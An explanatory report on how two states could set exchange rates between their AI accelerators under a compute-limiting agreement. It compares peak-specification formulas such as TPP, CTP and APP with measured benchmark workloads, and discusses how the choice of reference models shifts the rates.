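# Reference workloads for setting exchange rates between rival states' AI accelerators

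## What an exchange rate between AI chips is

An exchange rate between AI accelerators is the number of one state's accelerators that count as one of the other's under an agreement. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Huawei Ascend processor. Two states that agreed to limit their computing power would need such a rate if their chips differed, because counting chips alone would give a fast chip and a slow one the same weight.

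Suppose a treaty caps each state at one million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing capacity of one million Nvidia H100 chips. State A owns H100s and may hold one million of them. State B builds its own accelerators. If the exchange rate counts each of B's chips as 0.8 of an H100, B may hold 1,000,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 million of them. At a rate of 0.6, it may hold 1.67 million, about 417,000 more. Either fleet counts as one million H100-equivalents. If B's chips actually do 80% of the work of an H100 but the negotiators set the rate at 0.6, B ends up with the computing capacity of 1.33 million H100s, a third above the cap. If the chips do 60% of the work and they set the rate at 0.8, B ends up with the capacity of only 750,000 H100s.

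The negotiators could take the exchange rate from a data sheet or from a test. A data sheet lists a chip's peak specification, which is its highest theoretical arithmetic rate or memory bandwidth. A test measures delivered throughput, the useful work the chip does per second on a real task. A fair test would require both sides to run the same reference workload, which is a task whose model, data, settings and quality target are fixed in advance.

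### Converting chips by peak specification

One draft treaty, which would prohibit the building of artificial superintelligence, contains a full set of definitions for the data-sheet method. It equates one H100-equivalent with one Nvidia H100 in its SXM (server module) version, with 990 TFLOP/s in FP16, and with a TPP of 15,840. A TFLOP/s is a trillion floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication, and FP16 is a number format that stores each number in 16 bits. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is the score that US export controls use. The draft calculates it as

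TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied.

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The H100 can perform 495 trillion of these operations a second in FP16, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The draft excludes "sparse" rates, which chips reach by skipping zeros. Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a chip that runs exactly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones has the same TPP for both.

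The draft's controls apply to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. Chips belong to one cluster if they sit in the same place, if the links between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three ordinary eight-GPU H100 servers in one building exceed the threshold, as does a CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 Ascend chips. The draft calls the total "aggregate effective computing capacity", but the word "effective" doesn't change the calculation, which just adds up the chips' TPP scores. An accelerator with a TPP of 12,672 therefore counts as 0.8 of an H100 however fast or slow it runs an actual model.

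For training, the draft instead counts operations performed, or FLOP, using either their FP16 equivalent or the raw number in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. The draft does not spell out the conversion to FP16. If it goes by bit length, as TPP does, then 10²⁴ operations in 32-bit numbers count as 2 × 10²⁴, while 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit numbers still count as 10²⁴, not half that. An H100 that switches to 8-bit arithmetic and doubles its speed would thus use up a training allowance twice as fast, although its TPP would stay the same. A treaty that limits both chips and training runs would therefore have to use two units that do not quite match.

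*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². At the peak FP16 rate, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²². A million H100s could, in theory, pass the higher limit in 17 minutes. This is why the plan relies on finding and monitoring chips, and why the conversion between different chips would matter so much to the parties. The researchers say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

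### Why delivered throughput differs from the peak

No real training run keeps its chips at the peak rate. Scher and colleagues themselves assume 50% utilization when they estimate what training costs on Nvidia's B200 GPUs. The share of peak performance lost depends on the chip and the task, so it doesn't cancel out when two chips are compared, and peak specifications alone don't give a good exchange rate.

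A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the developer runs the model over huge quantities of text and adjusts the parameters after each step. In inference, the finished model is used to answer requests, in two phases called prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. Each parameter it fetches from memory serves many tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. It has to fetch the parameters again for every step, so memory bandwidth tends to be the bottleneck.

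A chip's useful arithmetic can fall far below its peak rate. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s) has a peak rate on 16-bit numbers of 21,000 ÷ 16, or about 1,312 TFLOP/s. Suppose it runs a model with 50 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some. At 16 bits each, the parameters fill 100 gigabytes, so the chip can read through them 65 times a second and a single user gets at most 65 tokens a second. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the chip does about 6.5 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, half a percent of its peak.

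A rival chip with the same TPP and half the memory bandwidth has an exchange rate of 1.0 by the TPP formula and 0.5 on this decode task. On prefill of a long prompt, the rate should be close to 1.0. Under a cap of one million, the rival chip's owner may therefore hold one million or two million chips, depending on which task the parties agreed to run, even if nobody cheats or makes a measurement error.

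The result also depends on the task's settings. One is batch size, the number of sequences the chip processes together in one step. If the hypothetical chip serves 100 users at once, one pass through the parameters yields 100 tokens instead of one, and arithmetic becomes the limit only at a batch size of about 200. That estimate is optimistic because the chip must also store and read working data for each user, which grows with sequence length (the number of tokens in a training example, or in the prompt and answer of a request). Large batches of short requests therefore help a chip with strong arithmetic and modest memory, but long sequences reduce the benefit.

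Number formats matter for a similar reason. At 8 bits per parameter, the same model fills 50 gigabytes and the chip can decode 130 tokens a second, provided the answers stay good enough. A rival chip without fast 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic gains less from the change.

A large model also needs many chips at once. Its operators choose parallelism settings that divide the model and its data among the chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results and sometimes wait for one another. Fast links can therefore make up for slow arithmetic, or the reverse. The same chip may also run the same model much faster after engineers have spent months improving the software. TPP has no term for memory, links or software.

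### Existing benchmarks

Computer makers and their customers have long faced a commercial version of this problem, and the benchmarks they built for it are the nearest thing to a precedent.

MLPerf is a family of AI benchmarks run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality, and its inference tests measure throughput, often under a limit on response time. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Intel, server makers and cloud companies have taken part. They may enter a closed division, where everyone runs an equivalent model under the same rules, or an open one that allows changes.

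The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit whose members include chip makers, computer companies and universities. Its best-known benchmark suite, SPEC CPU, times general-purpose processors on a set of application programs and expresses each result as a ratio to that of a fixed reference machine. This ratio has the form of an exchange rate between the two machines.

Twice a year, a small group of computer scientists publishes TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Government laboratories, universities and companies voluntarily submit results from a single test, High-Performance Linpack, which measures how quickly a machine solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The list gives each machine's measured speed next to its theoretical peak.

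### Where matters stand

Current US export rules count accelerators by specification. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and comparable chips to China with a licence. The bureau, which administers export controls, will consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Exporters must show that the aggregate TPP of a product sent to China and Macau does not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

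This cap, expressed in units of computing power, compares each product only with itself, so the TPP scores cancel and no exchange rate is needed. If American customers have received 1.7 million H200s, China may receive up to 850,000, whatever an H200's score. Before export, the Bureau of Industry and Security does require an independent American laboratory to confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. The laboratory may test samples, and it checks the chips against their data sheet without running an agreed AI workload.

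Anyone who compares American chips with Chinese ones needs an exchange rate. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the export cap at almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, mostly H200s with some AMD chips. It compared this with two forecasts of China's production for 2026. One had Huawei making 300,000 of its 910C accelerators, and the other had it making 600,000 of them plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. CNAS converted the chips by total processing performance (TPP), assumed that a 910D would match an H100, and averaged the forecasts to get 390,000 H200-equivalents.

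If the H100 and H200 are treated as equal in TPP, those figures imply that one 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H200. If a test of delivered throughput put the 910C at 0.6 instead, the average would fall to 320,000, and the permitted imports would be nearly 2.8 times Chinese production, rather than the 2.3 times that the published figures give. The 0.6 is only an illustration, but it shows how much a policy argument can depend on a conversion described in one sentence of an appendix.

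In November the US government went a step further and wrote a TPP total into a rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for covered chips if they know the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP. Linked data centers count together. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Here TPP does act as an exchange rate, because the total may include several kinds of accelerator.

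The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The same number can apply to both chips because their peak arithmetic performance is the same, although the H200 has larger, faster memory and should decode faster. The threshold is about 47 times the draft treaty's 16 H100-equivalents.

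The H200 cap may not matter much for now. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments instead agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. China's account, in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to notify each other of incidents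 rather than build comprehensive governance of AI. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

The agenda for the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, fits that reading. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the testing of advanced models before release, human control of the technology and the incident channel. Afterwards he said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces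 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promised greater cooperation on AI in general terms. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", but the other accounts do not confirm this, so it would be unwise to rely on it much.

None of these accounts mentions a limit on computing power or a unit for measuring it. No known agreement or official proposal between any states sets an exchange rate between accelerators by benchmarking them.

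## Calculated formula or measured benchmark

The two states could also combine data sheets with measurement by testing a sample of machines once and using the results to set the weights in a formula. Each later machine would then need only a calculation.

Governments faced this choice when they restricted exports of supercomputers. The machines came in two main architectures. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, while a scalar processor handles one number, or a few, at a time. Export officials wanted a single threshold for both, so they needed a common unit, and by 2006 the United States was using its third.

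### The processor data rate and CTP

The first unit, the processor data rate, was close to the peak speed that manufacturers advertised. In *If You Like Pointless Exercises* (1991), a Computerworld column, Gordon Bell called it acceptable for anyone who insisted on a single number for 64-bit arithmetic. An official could check it by experiment, and Bell wanted the rules to require a machine to reach its rated speed on a test program.

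In August 1991 the US Department of Commerce changed to Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which it expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) reprinted the method in the rule that retired CTP for computers. The exporter first worked out how many operations per second each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit, could perform. The exporter then adjusted this rate, R, for word length, which is the number of bits in the numbers the element works on:

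TP = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96).

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. If an element could work at several word lengths, the highest result became its theoretical performance (TP). Finally, the exporter added up the elements:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ.

The formula counted the fastest element in full and multiplied each of the others by a factor, C, that depended on how the elements were connected. C was 0.75 for elements that shared memory. For elements joined by data channels, it was 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 beyond that, and channels slower than 20 megabytes per second usually lowered it further. A machine with 128 identical elements therefore scored 96.25 times as much as a single element if they shared memory, and 72.25 times as much if fast channels joined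 them. With channels of 10 megabytes per second, the multiple fell to about 41 if the elements were reasonably fast.

Unlike TPP, CTP had a term for the links between processors, but its constants became outdated. By 2006 the same regulations controlled separate interconnection equipment only above 1.25 gigabytes per second, more than 60 times the speed above which CTP treated all channels alike.

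### Bell's objection

Bell attacked CTP while it was still a proposal. He wrote that no machine could deliver the performance CTP implied, because the score combined logical, integer and floating-point operations with word lengths, data rates and constants into a total that corresponded to nothing physical. A computer that was quick at logical operations on 16-bit data could score as high as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The rating might be too high or too low for any real program, more or less at random.

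Bell wanted the government to use tests that computer and chip makers already knew. He named Linpack, the Livermore kernels (short loops from scientific programs at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory) and SPECmarks (scores on SPEC's suite of programs). Officials would pick one or two of these as control thresholds, depending on what they wanted to prevent, such as weapons calculations, real-time control or decryption. He also wanted suppliers to propose a metric that changed over time, once the government had stated its aims.

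Bell was chief scientist at Stardent, a computer maker, and he complained that CTP would bring makers of powerful workstations under the controls. His technical point does not depend on his commercial interest. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, drew the same distinction in *Export Controls* (1998). It said that a higher MTOPS score in principle meant greater raw performance, but did not show how a particular machine would actually perform on a given application.

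His remedy makes the benchmark depend on the purpose, so the parties have to agree on the purpose before they can agree on the rate. One government might worry most about training new models, and the other about running many copies of existing ones. Both could accept measurement in principle and still want different workloads.

The Commerce Department kept CTP for nearly 15 years and raised the thresholds instead. In 1992 a computer rated above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, written for Congress, that the threshold for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS by March 2002. They put most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold. Officials would have had to keep raising the thresholds under Bell's benchmarks too, since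 faster machines score higher on any test.

CTP was good enough for choosing a rough threshold, and even its critics used it. In *Building on the Basics*, a study commissioned by the departments of Commerce and Defense, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) objected that CTP left out communication between computers, on which some military applications depended. They still expressed their proposed limits in CTP's unit, MTOPS. They judged that governments could no longer control machines below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and found a group of important military research applications starting at about 7,000.

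Clusters of ordinary computers caused more trouble. In August 2000 the US government set the licence threshold for countries such as China and Russia at 28,000 MTOPS per machine, but people had already built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that government and industry experts called MTOPS outdated and invalid. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three alternatives, but none would have solved the clustering problem. A benchmark on single machines would have had the same weakness. An agreement that caps a state's total computing power is less vulnerable to clustering, because every chip counts toward the cap wherever it is.

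### The 2004 assessment and the 2006 rule

In 2004 the departments of Defense and Energy assessed the government's requirements and benchmark tests. Officials concluded from the review that CTP did not distinguish vector supercomputers, which mattered more for national security, from machines that anyone could build out of cheap microprocessors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, CTP also overstated the scientific capability of the cheaper machines by up to a factor of two because it counted operations on short words.

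If a unit can perform either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations in each cycle, CTP scores it 1 × 1 = 1 for the long operation and 4 × ½ = 2 for the short ones, and uses the higher figure. By then ordinary microprocessors had short-word instructions of this kind for multimedia, which did not speed up a physicist's 64-bit simulation. TPP avoids this inflation because it weights operations in proportion to their bit length.

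The new unit was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). It counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ.

Here R is a processor's peak rate, its operations per cycle times its clock frequency. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A processor without 64-bit arithmetic, such as an accelerator built only for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, scores zero. This made sense in 2006, when officials cared about scientific simulation, but it means a choice of workload is built into the formula, even though nobody has to run one to use it.

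The bureau based the weights on measurements. It chose 0.9 after analyzing applications and High Performance Linpack results. It called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of the relative performance of vector and other machines over a representative range of applications, but conceded that efficiency varied widely. The bureau's explanation of the weights left out the applications' names and individual results, so an outsider could not recalculate the weights.

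The explanation allows two readings of the lower weight, 0.3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's technical advisory committee, whose members came from industry and government, developed the formula. The bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) describes the higher weight, 0.9, as based on the observed percentage of peak performance. If 0.3 is also a share of peak performance, one vector processor counts as three others with the same peak. If 0.3 is instead the ratio of the other machines' performance to that of vector machines, the lower weight should be 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and one vector processor would count as about 3.3 others. The difference hardly matters for a licence threshold, but under a cap of one million vector processors, the second reading would allow a state that built the other kind about 333,000 more processors.

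The United States and Japan proposed the new unit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The members accepted it unanimously in December 2005, with a threshold of 0.75 WT. A vector machine with a peak of 1 teraflop scores 0.9, above the threshold. A non-vector machine with a peak of 2.4 teraflops scores 0.72 if all its processors count, which is below it. The threshold corresponds to 0.83 teraflops of vector peak or 2.5 teraflops of non-vector peak, so the exchange rate is three non-vector teraflops to one vector teraflop.

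Two machines in the guide show the effect at a larger scale. An NEC SX-8 with 512 vector processors has a peak of 8.2 teraflops and scores 7.37 WT. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 ordinary AMD processors scores only 6.39 WT, although its peak of 21.3 teraflops is 2.6 times as high. If the SX-8 reached 90% of its peak on a task and the XT3 reached 60%, the SX-8's measured rate per teraflop of peak would be 1.5 times the XT3's, but the XT3 would be well ahead overall.

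The rule about which processors to count matters more than the weights. All of the XT3's processors count because a proprietary network connects them. If ordinary Ethernet or InfiniBand connects a cluster's nodes, the exporter counts only the fastest node. Such a cluster with 1,024 four-processor nodes, using AMD processors as fast as the XT3's, has the same peak of 21.3 teraflops but scores 0.00624 WT, about a thousandth of the XT3's score.

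The cluster did more than a thousandth of the work. But anyone could buy the parts, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had set the threshold partly because of the Chinese commodity clusters already on the TOP500 list. APP rated machines by what governments could usefully control as well as by what the machines could do. An exchange rate between two states' total computing power would have to leave out whether governments could usefully control the machines.

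### Why the bureau rejected richer formulas

Since 1999 people had suggested alternatives to CTP, from simply counting processors to formulas with terms for memory or interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected them all. Some raised problems of definition, and others needed even more of the vendors' proprietary data than CTP did. The bureau's guide required a rating to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as one number. A benchmark depends on software almost by definition, since compilers and tuning could, according to the guide, double an application's performance in some cases.

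McLoughlin and Fergusson report GAO's finding that industry and researchers had no agreed definition of a processor, which made even counting processors difficult. Modern accelerators raise the same problem, since some packages contain two dies. APP avoids it by adding up arithmetic rates however the manufacturer packages the circuits, but some computers are still hard to rate. One computer in the guide, the SRC-7, uses reprogrammable chips whose arithmetic rate depends on how the user configures them. Its APP therefore has to be calculated from a measurement, which the guide describes as empirically found, of up to 50 operations per cycle for each chip.

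This kind of ambiguity remains in US controls on AI chips, which also rely on a calculated operation rate. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, asks the bureau for more guidance on calculating that rate for general-purpose processors, whose makers often do not report it.

The objection about proprietary data has weakened for accelerators. The licensing policy for the H200 already limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP, so exporters have to state both. Negotiators would still have to agree on how to combine them. Suppose they take a weighted average of the ratio of the two chips' TPP and the ratio of their memory bandwidths. For a rival chip with the same TPP and half the bandwidth, a weight of 0.8 on TPP gives a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, while a weight of 0.3 gives 0.65. The first weight suits prefill and the second suits decode, so the parties would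 again be arguing about workloads when they chose the weights.

### Limits of the precedent

The states that created these units used them to restrict sales to other countries, not to limit their own computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the practice from CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology transfers to the Soviet bloc, through a 1984 US-Japanese supercomputer agreement to Wassenaar. Each Wassenaar member still makes its own licensing decisions. China was not a member and had no say in the rate. Russia and Bulgaria were members, but the stricter US thresholds applied to both when Wassenaar adopted APP.

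The rate also affected few licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change from CTP to APP to cut applications for high-performance computers by about 90%, which meant six fewer in six months. Under a cap on total computing power, by contrast, an error in the exchange rate would apply to every accelerator a state owns.

Allies that used the same unit could still disagree about the threshold. In 1993 the United States raised its threshold under the agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested against the unilateral decision and raised its own only to 1,500.

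Rivals would also have reasons to exploit rules that work well enough for exporters. Under the guide, a manufacturer's manual or brochure counts as evidence that processors can work simultaneously. Companies advertise speed to sell computers, but a state under a cap would prefer its chips' data sheets to claim little. If only the manufacturer can unlock extra speed, the exporter calculates APP for the machine as shipped and recalculates it after an upgrade. A state could have its manufacturer unlock the chips after they were counted. A processor qualifies as a vector processor, with a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.3, only if, among other things, its vector registers hold at least 64 numbers each. If they held 63, a state could have three times as many of the processors under the same cap.

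### Comparing the three options

The strongest reason for a pure formula in export control was that any exporter had to be able to rate any computer from published data. Two states with rival AI industries would have far fewer products to rate, perhaps a dozen important accelerator models between them, some made in the hundreds of thousands, so they could test each model. Measurement therefore looks more practical for them than it did for the Commerce Department, if they can agree on the workload and get access to the chips.

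Measured weights could still be useful between rounds of tests. For example, a rival accelerator might count as 0.8 of an H100 by TPP. If the H100 delivers 40% of its peak on the reference workload and the rival delivers 30%, the rate becomes 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.6.

Suppose the rival's maker doubles the TPP in the next model without improving the memory. The old weight gives a rate of 1.2. If the new chip delivers only 20% of its peak, its true rate is 0.8, and the owner could fairly complain that the agreement counts each chip at 1.5 times its worth. The agreement would therefore need to require a test for each new model, or at least give either side the right to demand one.

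| Option | Cost | Disclosure required | Ease of checking | Sensitivity to workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate from peak specifications | Low; a desk calculation | Operation rates and number formats, often public | Easy on paper; confirming the data sheet takes sample chips | The rate stays the same for every task, so its error varies from task to task |
| Measure on reference workloads | High; hardware, engineers and time for each accelerator model | Access to the chips and to the software that runs the workload | Either side can repeat a test if it has that access | High; model and settings can change the rate |
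| Set a formula's weights by measurement | One round of tests, then a desk calculation for each new model | Peak specifications and the test results behind the weights | Easy for the calculation; the weights need shared results or repeat tests | Depends on the workloads in the original tests; weights go out of date as chips change |

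## Choosing the reference models

If the two states decide to measure, they next have to agree on what the chips will run. Supercomputing shows how much this matters, because its two best-known tests can rank the same machines in opposite orders.

### How the task can reverse a ranking

TOP500's test, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), solves a dense system of equations, in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. A processor can use each number many times after fetching it from memory, so the result depends mostly on arithmetic speed. A companion test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), solves a sparse system, in which each equation contains at most 27 unknowns. The processor does little work on each number it fetches, so the result depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

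China's Sunway TaihuLight ranked first on the TOP500 list of November 2017 but fifth on that month's HPCG list. Japan's K computer, about five years older, ranked tenth on TOP500 and first on HPCG.

| | Theoretical peak (PFLOP/s) | HPL (PFLOP/s) | HPCG (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight | 125.4 | 93.0 | 0.481 |
| K computer | 11.3 | 10.5 | 0.603 |
| TaihuLight ÷ K | 11.1 | 8.85 | 0.80 |

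The TaihuLight supercomputer is 8.85 times as fast as the K computer on the HPL benchmark, but only 0.80 times as fast on HPCG. If a treaty allowed each side the capacity of ten K computers, a state that built TaihuLights could have one under HPL and twelve under HPCG. TaihuLight's designers focused on arithmetic, giving it 11 times the K computer's peak rate, but both machines could fetch between five and six million gigabytes per second from memory.

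AI accelerators differ less than these two machines do, but their ranking can also change with the workload. AMD compared its MI355X with Nvidia's B200 in the MLPerf inference round of April 2026, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) gives AMD's percentages for eight-GPU servers. In the same test scenario, the MI355X reached 97% of the B200's throughput on Llama 2 70B, an older dense model from Meta, and 115% on GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Under a cap equivalent to one million B200s, a state using MI355Xs could hold 1.03 million of them if the Llama test set the exchange rate, but only 870,000 if the GPT-OSS test did.

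Against the B300, AMD's chip instead fell from 93% to 82% with the same change of model. Together, the percentages imply that the B300 is only 4% faster than the B200 on Llama 2 70B but 40% faster on GPT-OSS-120B, though Nvidia makes both. AMD chose these comparisons, and software differs between entries, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

### What different models demand of a chip

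Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 fills 671 gigabytes of memory and Llama fills 405, yet DeepSeek-V3 needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic for each token. A chip with plenty of memory but modest arithmetic speed will therefore compare better with other chips on DeepSeek-V3 than on Llama.

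DeepSeek-V3 also depends more on the links between chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Operators usually spread these over many chips, so tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts and return. Memory traffic depends on the number of users. One user's token goes to only a few experts, but the tokens of several hundred users together go to nearly all of them, so the chips have to read almost the whole model at every step.

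Attention, the mechanism by which a model consults earlier tokens, makes a further difference. The model stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token it has already processed. In each of its 126 layers, Llama 3.1 405B keeps eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to

126 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token.

DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values for each token into 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, it stores 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. For a request of 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7 gigabytes on top of its parameters, and Llama needs about 52. Long requests would therefore put a chip with little memory at a far greater disadvantage when running Llama than when running DeepSeek-V3.

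Alibaba's video model Wan 2.2 starts from random noise and refines all parts of a clip together over many passes, instead of writing one token after another. The chip uses each parameter it fetches on thousands of pieces of the clip, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, as it is in prefill. At the other extreme, recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on, look up scattered entries in very large tables and need memory more than arithmetic.

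### Models designed around particular chips

Some developers choose a model's structure to suit the chips they own. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 kept the H100's speed in the formats that AI models use, but Nvidia cut the bandwidth of its links to other GPUs from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with US export controls. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company worked around this. Each token needs eight experts. If these were in eight different servers, the token would cross the slow network between servers eight times. DeepSeek's router confines each token to experts in at most four servers, so it crosses at most four times, and the faster links inside each server then carry it to the individual experts. The company also trained V3 largely in an 8-bit floating-point format,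 which the H800 runs at twice its 16-bit speed and which Huawei's 910C does not support in hardware.

The MLPerf training test inherits some of this. In its description of the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, MLCommons (2026) spreads each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers and keeps the limit of four servers per token. It also lists 160 experts, which does not divide evenly by 64, while DeepSeek's technical report lists 256, or four per GPU. An agreement would have to get such details right, because they determine how much data the chips exchange.

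Huawei has designed models for its own chips. Its engineers simulated many layouts on Ascend hardware before settling on Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters that they trained on about 6,000 Ascends. In the smaller Pangu Pro MoE, they divided the experts into groups and made each token use the same number of experts from every group. With one group on each chip, all the chips get equal work and none has to wait for an overloaded one. That would help Nvidia's chips too, so a model designed for one accelerator won't necessarily run badly on another.

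Google's results support this. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* reports that no rival of Nvidia entered a DeepSeek-V3 result in June 2026. Google entered one in November, using its own Ironwood chips. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report, gives times of 1.70 minutes on 8,192 Ironwoods and 1.38 minutes on 10,240 of Nvidia's GB300s. That is about 13,900 chip-minutes for Google and 14,100 for Nvidia, practically a tie. On smaller clusters, of 2,048 Ironwoods and 1,024 GB300s, each GB300 did about 25% more work per minute than each Ironwood. Other chip designs can evidently compete on a model shaped by an Nvidia chip, although Google's engineers may have needed a lot of work to achieve this.

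A state under a cap, unlike a company that enters MLPerf, gains if its own chips look slow, because slower chips count for less against the cap. If DeepSeek-V3 runs well on Nvidia's chips and less well on Ascends, China would gain from using it as a reference model. The United States would gain from using Huawei's Pangu. Both models are Chinese, so a negotiator can't tell from a model's nationality which side it favors.

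### The MLPerf suites and who selects them

MLPerf already uses models from both countries. NVIDIA (2026) lists seven tests in the training round of June 2026, version 6.0, and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports two additions in November. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* describes the models added in the April inference round, including the suite's first vision-language and video models. The table leaves out two smaller Llama models and an object-detection test for small devices. Its last column follows from each model's structure and would vary with the test settings.

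| Model | Developer | MLPerf suite in 2026 | Parameters | Likely main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | Training and inference | 405 billion, all used | Arithmetic in training, memory in decode |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | DeepSeek (China) | V3 in training, R1 in inference | 671 billion, 37 billion per token | Memory capacity and links between chips |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI (US) | Inference | 117 billion, 5.1 billion per token | Memory bandwidth |
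| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI (US) | Training | 21 billion, 3.6 billion per token | Modest; it can train on one eight-GPU server |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Alibaba (China) | Inference | 235 billion, 22 billion per token | Arithmetic for images, memory for answers |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba (China) | Training, from v6.1 | 397 billion in total | A mix, since the model generates text and learns from it |
| Wan 2.2 | Alibaba (China) | Inference | 14 billion at each step | Arithmetic |
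| FLUX.1 (images) | Black Forest Labs (Germany) | Training | 12 billion | Arithmetic |
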